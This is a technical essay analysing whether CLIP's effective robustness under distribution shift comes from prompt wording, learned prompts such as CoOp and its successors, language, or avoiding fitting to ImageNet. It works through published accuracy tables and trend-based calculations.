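A classifier that guesses on every fifth image gains 2.6 points of effective robustness while losing about 15 points of accuracy everywhere. This happens because the baseline trend is steep in this region. Guessing on the first 1% of images lowers shifted accuracy by 0.73 points, but it lowers the accuracy predicted by the trend by 1.07 points. Effective robustness peaks when the head classifies about 82% of the images. Below that, the trend flattens and effective robustness falls.

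A badly worded prompt can look more robust than a good one merely because it is less accurate. The fair comparison for a prompt variant is a mixture of the original head's predictions and random guesses that has the same ImageNet accuracy as the variant. Mixing in guesses lowers ImageNet and shifted accuracy in the same proportion, so the variant beats the mixture only if its ratio of shifted to ImageNet accuracy is higher than the original head's.

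Averaging templates seems to help slightly more under shift than its ImageNet gain alone would suggest. If the ViT-B/16 ensemble guessed on 2.4% of images, its accuracy would fall to 66.73% on ImageNet, the same as the single prompt's, and to 58.0% on the four shifted sets. The single prompt scores 57.2% on the shifted sets, 0.8 points lower. With ResNet-50, the gap is 1.2 points.

Fang and colleagues conclude that prompts are not the source of CLIP's robustness. The experiment supports this for the wording, especially because it included random-word templates, which should have removed any benefit that depended on a sensible template. But all of the hundred-odd runs used heads built from text. None compared these with heads fitted to images, so the result doesn't explain why fitted heads are less robust.

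### Names chosen for the test set

So far, the classes have been ImageNet's. A zero-shot head can also use the test set's class names, and Radford and colleagues found that this raises effective robustness by 5 points on average over their seven shifts. This comparison doesn't need the random-guessing control. Because the ImageNet head is the same, the trend predicts the same shifted accuracy, and each point of accuracy gained on the shifted test set adds a point of effective robustness.

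A few datasets account for most of the improvement. An average gain of five points over seven test sets totals 35 points, and ObjectNet contributes only 2.3 of them. Four of the other sets already use ImageNet's classes, which leaves roughly 33 points for the two sets of video frames, where ImageNet's classes fit badly. Those two sets gain an average of about 16 points, far more than the gain from using an ensemble of prompts instead of a single one.

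ObjectNet's gain is more surprising because its makers designed it to overlap with ImageNet, yet their names for the shared objects work better than ImageNet's. Some of ImageNet's names may be poor. *Learning To Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (Parisot, 2023) treats class names as potentially suboptimal or wrong and learns replacement word vectors from images, so the name becomes another fitted part of the head.

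### Descriptions written by language models

Templates describe how an image might look but give the text encoder no information about the object beyond its name. Pratt's method, CuPL, gets that information from GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. For each class, CuPL gives GPT-3 questions such as "What does a marimba look like?" and uses the answers as prompts, such as "A marimba is a large wooden percussion instrument that looks like a xylophone." The class vector is the average of the text vectors, as in an ordinary ensemble. For ImageNet, CuPL needs five hand-written questions instead of 80 templates.

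Pratt reports the following ImageNet accuracies, with a standard baseline high enough to imply a larger encoder than ViT-B/16:

| Prompts for each class | ImageNet |
|---|---|
| First sentence of the Wikipedia article | 68.20 |
| WordNet definition | 73.44 |
| "a photo of a {}" | 73.46 |
| One generated sentence | 74.24 |
| Ten generated sentences, from one question | 75.71 |
| 80 standard templates | 75.54 |
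| Full set of generated sentences | 76.69 |
| Generated sentences and standard templates together | 76.51 |

The full set beats the standard templates by 1.15 points. A single generated sentence beats "a photo of a {}" by 0.8 points, and averaging ten sentences instead of using one adds about 1.5 more, so averaging contributes at least as much as the description itself. Accurate information is evidently not enough, since WordNet's definitions do no better than the plain template and Wikipedia's opening sentences do much worse. They may cover history or taxonomy rather than visible appearance.

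A stricter test would replace the words in the descriptions with random ones, keeping the number and length of the sentences the same. If accuracy didn't change, the descriptions would be helping only by adding variety to the average. Fang and colleagues used random templates as a related control, but these replaced phrases such as "a photo of", not descriptions of the object.

The score also depends on which language model writes the sentences. Sentences from GPT-J-6B, a small open model, score 75.62%, barely above the hand-written templates, while sentences from ChatGPT score 76.09%. Some individual classes gain around 40 points, far more than the average across the benchmark.

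On shifted images, the advantage is smaller. Pratt gives results for two sets:

| Test set | Standard templates | Generated descriptions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.54 | 76.69 | +1.15 |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.86 | 70.85 | +0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.60 | 60.05 | +0.45 |

Pratt describes CuPL as maintaining CLIP's robustness, which is true of raw accuracy, but effective robustness probably falls a little. The milder trend, which roughly matches ImageNetV2, predicts a gain of about 1.5 points on that dataset, and the actual gain is 1.0. For sketches, the harsher trend predicts a gain of 1.6 points, compared with an actual gain of 0.45, but its slope is invented, so the true expected gain could differ.

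Descriptions of how an object normally looks may also suit photographs better than drawings. The standard templates mention sketches, while a sentence about a dog's long, silky coat is of limited use for recognising a line drawing of the dog. ImageNet-R would have been a harder test, because the standard templates gained most over a single prompt there.

### Is a tuned prompt still zero-shot?

A text classifier is called "zero-shot" regardless of how a person chose its prompts. If someone tries a template, checks its accuracy on labelled ImageNet images and keeps or rejects it based on the result, the labels have influenced the classifier.

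The labels can't have influenced the zero-shot classifier very much through the choice of prompts. Picking the best of 1,000 candidate wordings takes at most about 10 bits of information from the labels (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), whereas logistic regression adjusts 512,000 numbers. For a head that is right about 70% of the time, the standard error on 50,000 test images is about 0.2 points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good, independent wordings would score about 0.7 points above its true accuracy. The excess would be smaller in practice because different wordings mostly get the same images right. The 4.4-point difference between bare class names and the full ensemble is far too large to come from picking lucky wordings.

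The list of seven prompts beats the full 80 by a few tenths of a point on ImageNet, but selection could explain that gap. The full set or a single plain prompt would make a cleaner comparison with a fitted head. The choice doesn't change the main conclusion about linear probes, because under shift the 16-shot probe scores more than 10 points lower than even "a photo of a {}".

Hand-written templates require no labelled images, but Pratt points out that they often encode facts about a dataset. For example, "a toy {}" assumes that some of the images will show toys. The standard prompts for satellite images include "satellite photo of {}", and those for pets add "a type of pet". Someone who writes "a sketch of a {}" adapts the head to sketches without seeing any labelled ones. A user who knows what kind of images to expect can legitimately use this information, but it goes beyond the class names.

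Researchers also apply the same templates to models that weren't used to tune them. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, 2026) trained 60 CLIP models from scratch, one for each combination of five image encoder sizes, six text encoder sizes and two datasets, and evaluated them with the 2021 templates. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. With an 86-million-parameter image encoder, average accuracy over 30 tasks was 38.1% with an 18-million-parameter text encoder and 37.7% with a 63-million-parameter one.

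Linear probes on the same models showed no such decline, which suggests that the image features had not got worse. Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting by the oversized text encoder, and stronger weight decay on that encoder reversed the decline. So the same sentence can produce a worse class vector when a larger network encodes it, and better wording may not fix this.

Tuning prompts by hand on ImageNet has not had the same effect as fitting a probe. The full ensemble of prompts was more accurate than a single prompt on ImageNet and on all four shifted sets, with both encoders. Some use of ImageNet labels is evidently compatible with robustness, at least when a person can only choose among English phrases and the text encoder turns those phrases into a classifier.

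## Do learned prompts such as CoOp and CoCoOp stay robust?

CoOp trains context vectors that need not correspond to any words, so it can find prompts that nobody could write by hand. With 16 labelled images per class, it gains about five points on ImageNet and usually one or two on the shifted test sets. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet gain would have improved more under shift, so CoOp reduces effective robustness, though by much less than a linear probe does.

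### How CoOp fits a prompt

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Compute W from the current context vectors and the fixed class names.
2. Score a batch of labelled images with W and convert the scores to probabilities.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p(correct class).
4. Trace the loss back through the frozen text encoder to find how it changes with each number in the context vectors, and adjust those numbers to lower it.

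Zhou and colleagues initialize the prompt with small random numbers and train it for 50 passes over the ImageNet training images. They use a very low learning rate for the first pass because gradients otherwise explode early in training. Their results are averages of three runs.

The gradients show how this differs from fitting a linear probe. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability of class i, let yᵢ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of wᵢ with respect to the context numbers v. With the same scale s for both heads, and ignoring the probe's penalty on large weights, the gradients for one image x are

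linear probe: ∂L/∂wᵢ = s(pᵢ − yᵢ)g(x)

CoOp: ∂L/∂v = s Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)Jᵢᵀg(x).

CoOp uses training images from all 1,000 classes to adjust the same context vectors, whereas a probe adjusts a separate vector for each class, moving it towards images of that class and away from images of other classes.

The factors (pᵢ − yᵢ) also sum to zero, so if the context changed every class vector in the same way, all the Jᵢ would be equal and the gradient would vanish. CoOp can therefore learn only from how a context interacts with particular class names, which is the term eₖᵢ in the earlier breakdown of hand-written templates. A prompt ensemble averages this term out, while CoOp fits it to ImageNet photographs, so there is some reason to expect them to behave differently under shift.

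Training the text encoder's output directly works less well than learning a prompt. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and 16 shots, CoOp reaches 62.95%, compared with 60.93% for adding a trained bias to the text encoder's output and 58.86% for adding a trained transformation layer. Zhou and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that gradients passing through the text encoder carry useful information.

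Learned prompts are hard to interpret. For ImageNet, the vocabulary words closest to the first three of 16 learned vectors are "potd", "that" and "filmed". Zhou and colleagues warn that the nearest word may not reflect a vector's meaning, so we can't tell from these words whether the prompt describes photographs.

### Accuracy with four encoders

With ViT-B/16 and four context vectors, CoOp raises ImageNet accuracy from 66.73% to 71.73% and mean accuracy on four shifted datasets from 57.2% to 59.4%. The table shows the change from a single hand-written prompt, in percentage points, for every encoder that Zhou and colleagues tested at 16 shots.

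| Encoder | M | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Mean of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 | +5.15 | +4.06 | +1.35 | +1.41 | +0.60 | +1.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | +4.77 | +3.77 | −0.58 | +0.47 | −1.04 | +0.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 4 | +4.72 | +3.79 | +1.69 | +1.55 | +0.60 | +1.91 |
| ResNet-101 | 16 | +5.34 | +3.85 | +0.37 | +0.84 | −1.38 | +0.92 |
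| ViT-B/32 | 4 | +4.29 | +3.45 | +0.66 | +1.77 | −0.21 | +1.42 |
| ViT-B/32 | 16 | +4.80 | +3.29 | −0.38 | +1.05 | −1.54 | +0.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 | +5.00 | +3.73 | +1.74 | +2.16 | +1.18 | +2.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | +5.19 | +3.35 | +0.56 | +0.64 | +0.36 | +1.23 |

(Zhou and colleagues list the zero-shot accuracy of ResNet-101 on ImageNet as 61.62% in one place and 61.26% in another. The changes above use 61.26%, which is close to the 61.24% reported by Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*.)

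In every row, accuracy rises most on ImageNetV2 among the four shifted sets, and rises least or falls most on ImageNet-R. Linear probes show the same order, with much larger losses. With ResNet-50 and 16 context vectors, CoOp scores below the zero-shot head on ImageNet-Sketch (32.74% against 33.32%) and ImageNet-R (54.96% against 56.00%).

The shorter context scores higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons on shifted sets, by about one point on average. On ImageNet itself, the longer context does better with three of the four encoders. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a shorter context overfits less because it has fewer parameters. They also find that longer contexts give higher average accuracy on 11 ordinary classification datasets, so choosing M by ordinary test accuracy may lead to a prompt that does worse under shift.

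### Does CoOp enhance robustness?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that CoOp "enhances CLIP's robustness to distribution shifts". If robustness means accuracy on shifted images, their results with M = 4 support this conclusion, since accuracy rises in 15 of 16 cases. Taori and colleagues call such a gain positive relative robustness.

Effective robustness gives a different answer. For ViT-B/16, the illustrative trend gives:

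- single prompt: 57.2 − 37.7 = 19.5 points
- CoOp with M = 4: 59.4 − 43.3 = 16.1 points
- CoOp with M = 16: 58.4 − 43.5 = 14.9 points
- 16-shot linear probe: 46.29 − 36.74 = about 9.5 points

CoOp with M = 4 gains 2.2 points, while the trend predicts a gain of 5.7. With the other three encoders, effective robustness falls by 2.7 to 2.8 points at M = 4.

The trend is invented, but CoOp's shifted accuracy rises by 0.44 points for each point gained on ImageNet, so its effective robustness falls on any trend with a slope above 0.44 between 67% and 72% ImageNet accuracy. A trend that subtracts a constant from the logit is that steep unless it predicts less than about 10% accuracy on the shifted images. For ImageNetV2 alone, the milder trend, which roughly matches published models, predicts a gain of 5.8 points. CoOp gains 3.7, so its effective robustness falls from 9.7 to 7.6.

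ImageNet-A is probably an exception, because its real trend is almost flat below 76% on ImageNet, and CoOp's accuracy is below 76% both before and after training. The trend would predict almost no improvement, and most of CoOp's 2.2-point gain would count as effective robustness. (An exact calculation would use ImageNet accuracy on the 200 matching classes.)

CoOp can also be compared with the single prompt without using a trend, by replacing some of its predictions with random guesses until the two have equal ImageNet accuracy. For CoOp with M = 4, this would mean guessing on 7% of images, which would lower its mean accuracy under shift to 55.2%, 2.0 points below the single prompt's 57.2%. In the same comparison, the prompt ensemble was 0.8 points above the single prompt, so CoOp's gain carries over to shifted images less well than the ensemble's.

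Zhou and colleagues also tested CoOp on DOSCO-2k, a collection of seven datasets in which the surroundings of the objects change between training and test images. With ViT-B/16, mean accuracy rises from 67.2% for the zero-shot head to 73.3% for CoOp. Across all four encoders, CoOp beats the zero-shot head in 27 of 28 comparisons. These results are good evidence that a learned prompt can help under shift, but they reveal little about effective robustness because they do not include accuracy on images with familiar surroundings. Some of the improvement must come from learning the task itself.

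### Against a prompt ensemble

The comparison so far uses a single hand-written prompt as the baseline. Zhou and colleagues compare CoOp with a prompt ensemble only on ImageNet, where CoOp is more accurate with every encoder. The test-time prompt tuning paper reports the 80-template ensemble's accuracies on shifted images, so we can extend the comparison to those. The two papers' single-prompt results agree to within about 0.1 points on average, so differences in evaluation code should have little effect here.

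| Test set | CoOp minus ensemble, ViT-B/16 | CoOp minus ensemble, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +3.39 | +3.52 |
| ImageNetV2 | +2.68 | +2.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.35 | −0.81 |
| ImageNet-A | +0.04 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet-R | −2.51 | −4.12 |
| Mean of the four shifted sets | −0.04 | −0.66 |

Even with M = 4, the better setting under shift, CoOp is no better on average than the ensemble. It is clearly better only on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the shifted set most similar to ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, the ensemble of 80 fixed English templates outperforms CoOp, whose prompt was fitted to 16,000 labelled photographs. Measured against the illustrative trend, effective robustness is 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 ensemble and 16.1 for CoOp.

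If the ensemble's lead on ImageNet-R comes from templates that name styles, CoOp is at a disadvantage there because it learns a single context, and minimizing the ImageNet loss does little to adapt that context to those styles. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining learned prompts with ensembling as future work. A useful experiment would fit several contexts, average their class vectors and check whether the gap on ImageNet-R closes.

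### A context that depends on the image

Zhou and colleagues designed CoCoOp to fix a different weakness of CoOp, its poor accuracy on classes left out of training. The Meta-Net, which shifts the context vectors to suit each image, has two linear layers with a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) between them. Training adjusts the original context vectors and the Meta-Net together, using the same cross-entropy loss as CoOp. Zhou and colleagues initialise four context vectors with the word vectors of "a photo of a". They train on one image at a time to save memory, since each image needs its own set of 1,000 prompts.

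Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, measured training times of 160 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 6 for CoOp. CoCoOp's ten passes over 16,000 images would therefore take about seven hours.

With ViT-B/16 and 16 shots, CoCoOp scores 71.02% on ImageNet and averages 59.9% on the four shifted test sets. A new run of CoOp in the CoCoOp paper scores 71.51% and 59.3%. CoCoOp is 0.1 points worse than CoOp on ImageNetV2 and 0.8 to 1.0 points better on the other three shifted sets. Zhou and colleagues take this to confirm that image-dependent prompts generalise better across domains.

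This conclusion seems too strong for a difference of 0.6 points. Zhu and colleagues trained both methods with 4 shots, and CoCoOp's mean over the four shifts was lower than CoOp's with all four encoders, by 0.4 points with ResNet-50 and 0.1 with the other three. The two papers used different numbers of shots, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but CoCoOp's advantage is evidently not consistent. There is also no obvious reason for the Meta-Net, which was trained only on ImageNet photographs, to handle sketches well.

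### Staying close to the hand-written prompt

Two later methods keep a fixed context and try to preserve what the hand-written prompt already provides. Zhu and colleagues' ProGrad (Prompt-aligned Gradient) changes the direction of each training step. It computes one gradient, G_d, from the labels and another, G_g, from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the zero-shot head's predicted probabilities and the current prompt's. This divergence grows as the two sets of predictions move apart.

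If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction (G_d · G_g ≥ 0), ProGrad follows G_d. Otherwise it uses

G_d − λ(G_d · G_g / ‖G_g‖²)G_g.

If G_g = (1, 0) and G_d = (−3, 4), their dot product is −3, so ProGrad with λ = 1 removes the conflicting component and follows (0, 4). A small step in that direction lowers the loss on the labels and, to a first approximation, does not move the predictions further from the zero-shot ones. With λ = 0, ProGrad reduces to CoOp.

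KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization), the method of Yao and colleagues, adds a penalty to CoOp's loss instead:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖²,

where N is the number of training classes and wᵢ⁰ is the class vector from "a photo of a {class}". The penalty acts on the text encoder's output, so the context vectors can move freely as long as the class vectors stay close to the originals. On ImageNet, raising λ from 0 to the chosen value of 8 reduces the mean squared distance from 0.18 to 0.006. For vectors of length one, these distances correspond to angles of about 24 and 4 degrees, so very small movements of the class vectors seem to be enough for most of the gain on ImageNet.

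The table shows results for ViT-B/16, including the mean over the same four shifted sets. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures and the illustrative trend. Every learned prompt in the table has four context vectors.

| Head | Shots | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 19.5 |
| Ensemble of 80 templates | 0 | 68.3 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
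| CoOp (Zhu and colleagues) | 4 | 69.9 | 58.3 | 17.2 |
| CoCoOp (Zhu and colleagues) | 4 | 70.1 | 58.2 | 16.7 |
| ProGrad (Zhu and colleagues) | 4 | 70.5 | 59.0 | 17.2 |
| CoOp (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 16.1 |
| CoCoOp (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 | 71.0 | 59.9 | 17.4 |
| ProGrad (Yao and colleagues) | 16 | 72.2 | 59.1 | 15.1 |
| KgCoOp (Yao and colleagues) | 16 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 17.4 |
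| Linear probe (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 | 65.9 | 46.3 | 9.5 |

At 4 shots, ProGrad beats CoOp by 0.7 points under shift. At 16 shots, it has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table but scores slightly below CoOp under shift. ProGrad's ImageNet accuracy is 1.8 points higher at 16 shots than at 4, but its accuracy under shift is almost the same. The two ProGrad results come from different papers, so training details other than the number of shots may also affect the comparison.

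KgCoOp has the highest mean under shift, at 60.11%, but its lead of 0.2 points over CoCoOp is too small to rank one above the other. Yao and colleagues seem to have reprinted the CoOp and CoCoOp results from the CoCoOp paper, since the figures are identical, so the comparison is between papers. In 4-shot experiments with ViT-B/16, Zhu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points over three runs for CoOp on individual shifted sets.

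The 16-shot learned prompts differ from one another by about one point and beat the linear probe by roughly 13 points. The best learned prompt beats the ensemble by 0.7 points under shift and by 2.9 on ImageNet.

Learned prompts were also less accurate than an averaged head in a comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, who gave equal weight to the zero-shot head and a linear head fitted to 16 images per class. With ViT-B/16, the averaged head scores 73.0% on ImageNet and 60.4% under shift, each at least one point higher than CoOp. It beats CoOp on every test set except ImageNet-A, where it trails by 0.1 points. Its effective robustness on the illustrative trend is 15.5 points, slightly below CoOp's because the averaged head is more accurate on ImageNet.

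### Classes left out of training

A learned prompt works with any class name, so it can classify objects for which it had no training images, whereas a linear probe has no class vector for them. Zhou and colleagues split the classes in each of 11 datasets, including ImageNet, into two equal groups, fitted prompts to 16 images per class from the first group, and tested the prompts on each group separately.

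| Head on ViT-B/16 | Classes used in training | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 |

The two groups of classes differ in difficulty, so scores are best compared within each column. Compared with hand-written prompts, CoOp gains 13.4 points on the classes used in training and loses 11.0 on the unseen ones. When Zhou and colleagues tested on all the classes together, CoOp scored 65.55%, almost the same as the hand-written prompts at 65.22%, and CoCoOp scored 69.13%.

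This is evidence of overfitting to class names rather than to a style of image. In the tests on shifted ImageNet sets, CoOp has trained on every class, so this failure does not directly affect those results. The loss varies greatly between datasets. Accuracy on unseen classes falls from 77.50% to 56.05% on the action-recognition dataset UCF101, but only from 68.14% to 67.88% on ImageNet. The ImageNet context is shared by 500 classes, which may make it less able to suit a few of them at the expense of others.

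CoCoOp's larger number of parameters does not alone explain its better result. Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 context vectors, or 30,720 parameters, to bring it close to CoCoOp's size. On the unseen half of ImageNet, this larger CoOp scored 65.34%, compared with 67.88% for the four-vector version and 70.43% for CoCoOp.

Yao and colleagues found that CoOp's relative loss on unseen classes tends to be larger on datasets where its class vectors have moved further from the hand-written ones. This correlation over 11 datasets could have other causes, but adding the KgCoOp penalty tests more directly whether the movement causes the loss. In their experiments, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen classes from 67.99% to 73.6% and lowered it on the training classes by 1.9 points.

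Yao and colleagues report 67.99% for CoOp on unseen classes, 4.8 points above the original 63.22%, although both figures are 16-shot averages over the same 11 datasets with the same encoder. They still quote 63.22% in their text. Both papers find that CoOp fails on unseen classes, but the size of the failure is uncertain because the difference between the two figures is nearly half of the original loss.

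### Tuning a prompt on the test image

Test-time prompt tuning uses no labelled training images. It adjusts the prompt separately for each test image. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a search for a context that gives consistent predictions across several altered versions of the image, such as different crops.

One way to measure consistency without using the correct answer is to average the predicted probabilities over the versions and compute the entropy of the result, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is low when the average strongly favours one class. For example, if one crop gives 90% terrier and 10% spaniel and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% for each and the entropy is 0.69. If a change of context made both crops give 90% terrier, the entropy would fall to 0.33.

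Test-time prompt tuning, like CoCoOp, produces class vectors that depend on the image. CoCoOp adjusts the prompt with a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, whereas test-time tuning derives the adjustment from the image being classified. Nothing in its objective favours ImageNet photographs over sketches, so it avoids the main reason to expect learned prompts to lose effective robustness. However, it requires an optimisation through the text encoder for every test image, and predictions that agree across crops can still be wrong. If CLIP classifies most crops of a terrier as a spaniel, tuning is likely to make the wrong prediction more confident.

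## Does the advantage come from language or from never being fitted to ImageNet?

A zero-shot head gets its class vectors from a text encoder, without using ImageNet training images. A linear probe differs in both ways, so either difference could explain its lower effective robustness. Heads that use neither a text encoder nor ImageNet labels have roughly as much effective robustness as zero-shot heads, which suggests that fitting to ImageNet matters more than language. But much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers usually changed the encoder along with the head.

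### What each explanation predicts

The advantage may come from what the text encoder learned from language. It was trained on 400 million captions, some of which presumably describe drawings and paintings, so its vector for "terrier" may suit a drawn terrier as well as a photographed one. If this is the source of the advantage, a head built without text should lack it, even if that head is never fitted to ImageNet's labels.

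According to the fitting explanation, class vectors learned from any sufficiently varied set of images would have the same advantage as vectors made from text, and the advantage disappears because logistic regression adapts the vectors to ImageNet's photographs. If so, a head built without text should match a zero-shot head until it is fitted to ImageNet.

CoOp can't distinguish between the two explanations because it uses both a text encoder and ImageNet labels. Its effective robustness is between that of a single prompt and that of a 16-shot probe, which is consistent with either explanation. A head that uses neither a text encoder nor ImageNet labels is more informative.

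### Class-mapped heads

Wortsman and colleagues made a classification head for the JFT-trained ViT-H/14 by reusing the weights of JFT categories that match ImageNet classes. This class-mapped head needs no text encoder or ImageNet images, although whoever matches the categories has to understand their names.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, built a zero-shot head from BiT (Big Transfer), a large ResNet trained on JFT. Where several JFT categories matched the same ImageNet class, they took the highest predicted probability. The BiT head was about five points less accurate on ImageNet than CLIP's best zero-shot head, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about the same. They concluded that zero-shot evaluation plays a significant role in CLIP's effective robustness.

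They also published the slope and intercept of their baseline trend for ImageNetV2:

logit(acc_V2) = 0.9225 · logit(acc_ImageNet) − 0.4896.

Applied to the original CLIP results, this gives:

- zero-shot head: 64.2% predicted, 70.1% actual, effective robustness 5.9 points
- linear probe: 75.8% predicted, 75.9% actual, effective robustness 0.1 points

The calculation agrees with their finding that CLIP's linear probe has no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

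However, a less accurate head can look robust on ImageNetV2. Suppose the linear probe guessed at random on about 17% of images. Its accuracy would fall to 71.2% on ImageNet, roughly the BiT head's level, and to 63.3% on ImageNetV2. The trend predicts 58.5% on ImageNetV2 at that ImageNet accuracy, so guessing alone would give the probe nearly 5 points of effective robustness. The BiT head's effective robustness is only slightly higher, so the comparison needs a harsher shift.

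The JFT-trained ViT-H/14 provides a comparison because Wortsman and colleagues tested both its class-mapped head and its fitted head on all five shifted sets. Only the head changes within each pair of rows below. The predictions come from the illustrative trend.

| Encoder and head | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 49.6 | 23.8 |
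| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, fitted | 85.2 | 72.6 | 63.4 | 9.2 |
| JFT ViT-H/14, class-mapped | 72.9 | 65.3 | 44.8 | 20.5 |
| JFT ViT-H/14, fitted | 84.0 | 67.5 | 61.3 | 6.2 |

Fitting a head to ImageNet lowers effective robustness by 14.6 points with CLIP and by 14.3 with the JFT model, which has no text encoder. Random guessing doesn't explain the class-mapped head's advantage here. If the fitted JFT head guessed at random often enough to match the class-mapped head's ImageNet accuracy, it would score 58.6% under shift, 6.7 points below the class-mapped head. The equivalent gap for CLIP is 8.1 points. Neither gap depends on an assumed trend, and comparing them suggests that language explains at most a small part of CLIP's advantage.

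The class-mapped weights also contain useful information that the fitted weights lack. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the two, with a coefficient of 0.8 on the fitted weights, the resulting model was 2.2 points more accurate than the fitted model under shift and within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

### Effective robustness during fitting

If fitting to ImageNet removes the advantage, the advantage should shrink during training. Andreassen and colleagues kept the pre-trained features of BiT models fixed, trained new ImageNet heads on them, and measured effective robustness after every pass over the training images.

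Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 peaked partway through training, then declined to zero as the head converged. During the decline, accuracy kept rising on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose more slowly than the baseline trend predicts from the gains on ImageNet.

A half-trained head makes many errors, so the peak might have been another effect of low accuracy. Networks that Andreassen and colleagues trained on ImageNet from random weights provide a partial control. These networks also passed through low accuracies but showed no effective robustness at any stage, so the peak seems to require features from a larger or more varied dataset.

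On ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, the one BiT model they tested kept some effective robustness even at the end of training, and they could not explain why these sets differ from ImageNetV2. CLIP's fitted head also does better than the illustrative trend on the mean of five sets, so the complete loss of effective robustness on ImageNetV2 shouldn't be taken as typical of every shift.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, starting training from a class-mapped head did not significantly change final effective robustness. Training the whole network instead of only the last layer also made little difference.

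They also found that their standard ImageNet models all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images. A JFT-trained BiT model classified about 10% of these correctly, and a zero-shot CLIP model about 8%. A model without a text encoder can therefore depart from the usual pattern of errors at least as much as CLIP does.

### Labels taken from captions

Fang and colleagues, whose prompt experiments had made wording an unlikely cause of CLIP's robustness, also tried to reproduce that robustness without a text encoder. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned images from Flickr, in three steps:

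1. They took a vision transformer pre-trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give altered versions of one image similar vectors.
2. They searched each image's title and description for ImageNet class names and their synonyms, and labelled the image if exactly one class matched.
3. They trained the network to predict these labels with an ordinary classification loss.

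The text search labelled 1,694,125 images, or 11.4% of the dataset, and covered 953 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Those classes ranged in size from one image to 280,351.

The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Fang and colleagues describe the two as similar in effective robustness, and the comparison with random guessing supports this. If CLIP guessed at random on about 6% of images, its accuracy would drop to 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.7% on the shifted sets, nearly the same as the classifier's.

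This result makes the fitting explanation more specific. Like a linear probe, the YFCC classifier learned free weights from labelled images, but those images were varied Flickr photographs rather than ImageNet's training set. Fitting a head to labels evidently doesn't have to reduce robustness. The choice of images matters, and language helped here only by making them easy to label.

Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, training a small CLIP model on captioned images drawn only from ImageNet. The captions were the original Flickr text, which they recovered for 463,622 training images. The model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet but averaged about 10% on the five shifted sets. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same images followed roughly the same trend. Starting from OpenAI's pre-trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness, so a text-derived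 head is not enough to make a model robust when the image encoder has learned only from ImageNet photographs.

A milder version of this experiment appears in work by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They trained one CLIP model on about 200 million web images and another on the same images plus ImageNet's training set, with captions such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. ImageNet made up less than 1% of the second model's data. Adding it raised zero-shot accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNetV2, but mean accuracy on the other four shifted sets rose by only 0.7. On the illustrative trend, effective robustness over all five falls from about 15 points to about 10. Both models classify with text embeddings, so the text encoder did not prevent the loss. (The added images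 changed the encoder too.)

The same problem affects any comparison between CLIP and the BiT or YFCC classifiers. Their encoders were trained differently from CLIP's, and BiT also differs in architecture and training images, so a classifier could match another's effective robustness by having a worse head on a better encoder. The two heads on the JFT ViT-H/14, and the BiT heads at different stages of training, avoid this problem, but their encoders were never trained on captions. A direct test on CLIP would freeze its encoder and fit a linear head to web images labeled from their captions, excluding ImageNet's training images.

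### Whose training distribution is ImageNet?

Effective robustness compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy. For a model trained on ImageNet, this accuracy measures performance on familiar data, but a zero-shot CLIP model was never trained on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues therefore call ImageNet the "reference distribution" instead of the usual "in-distribution".

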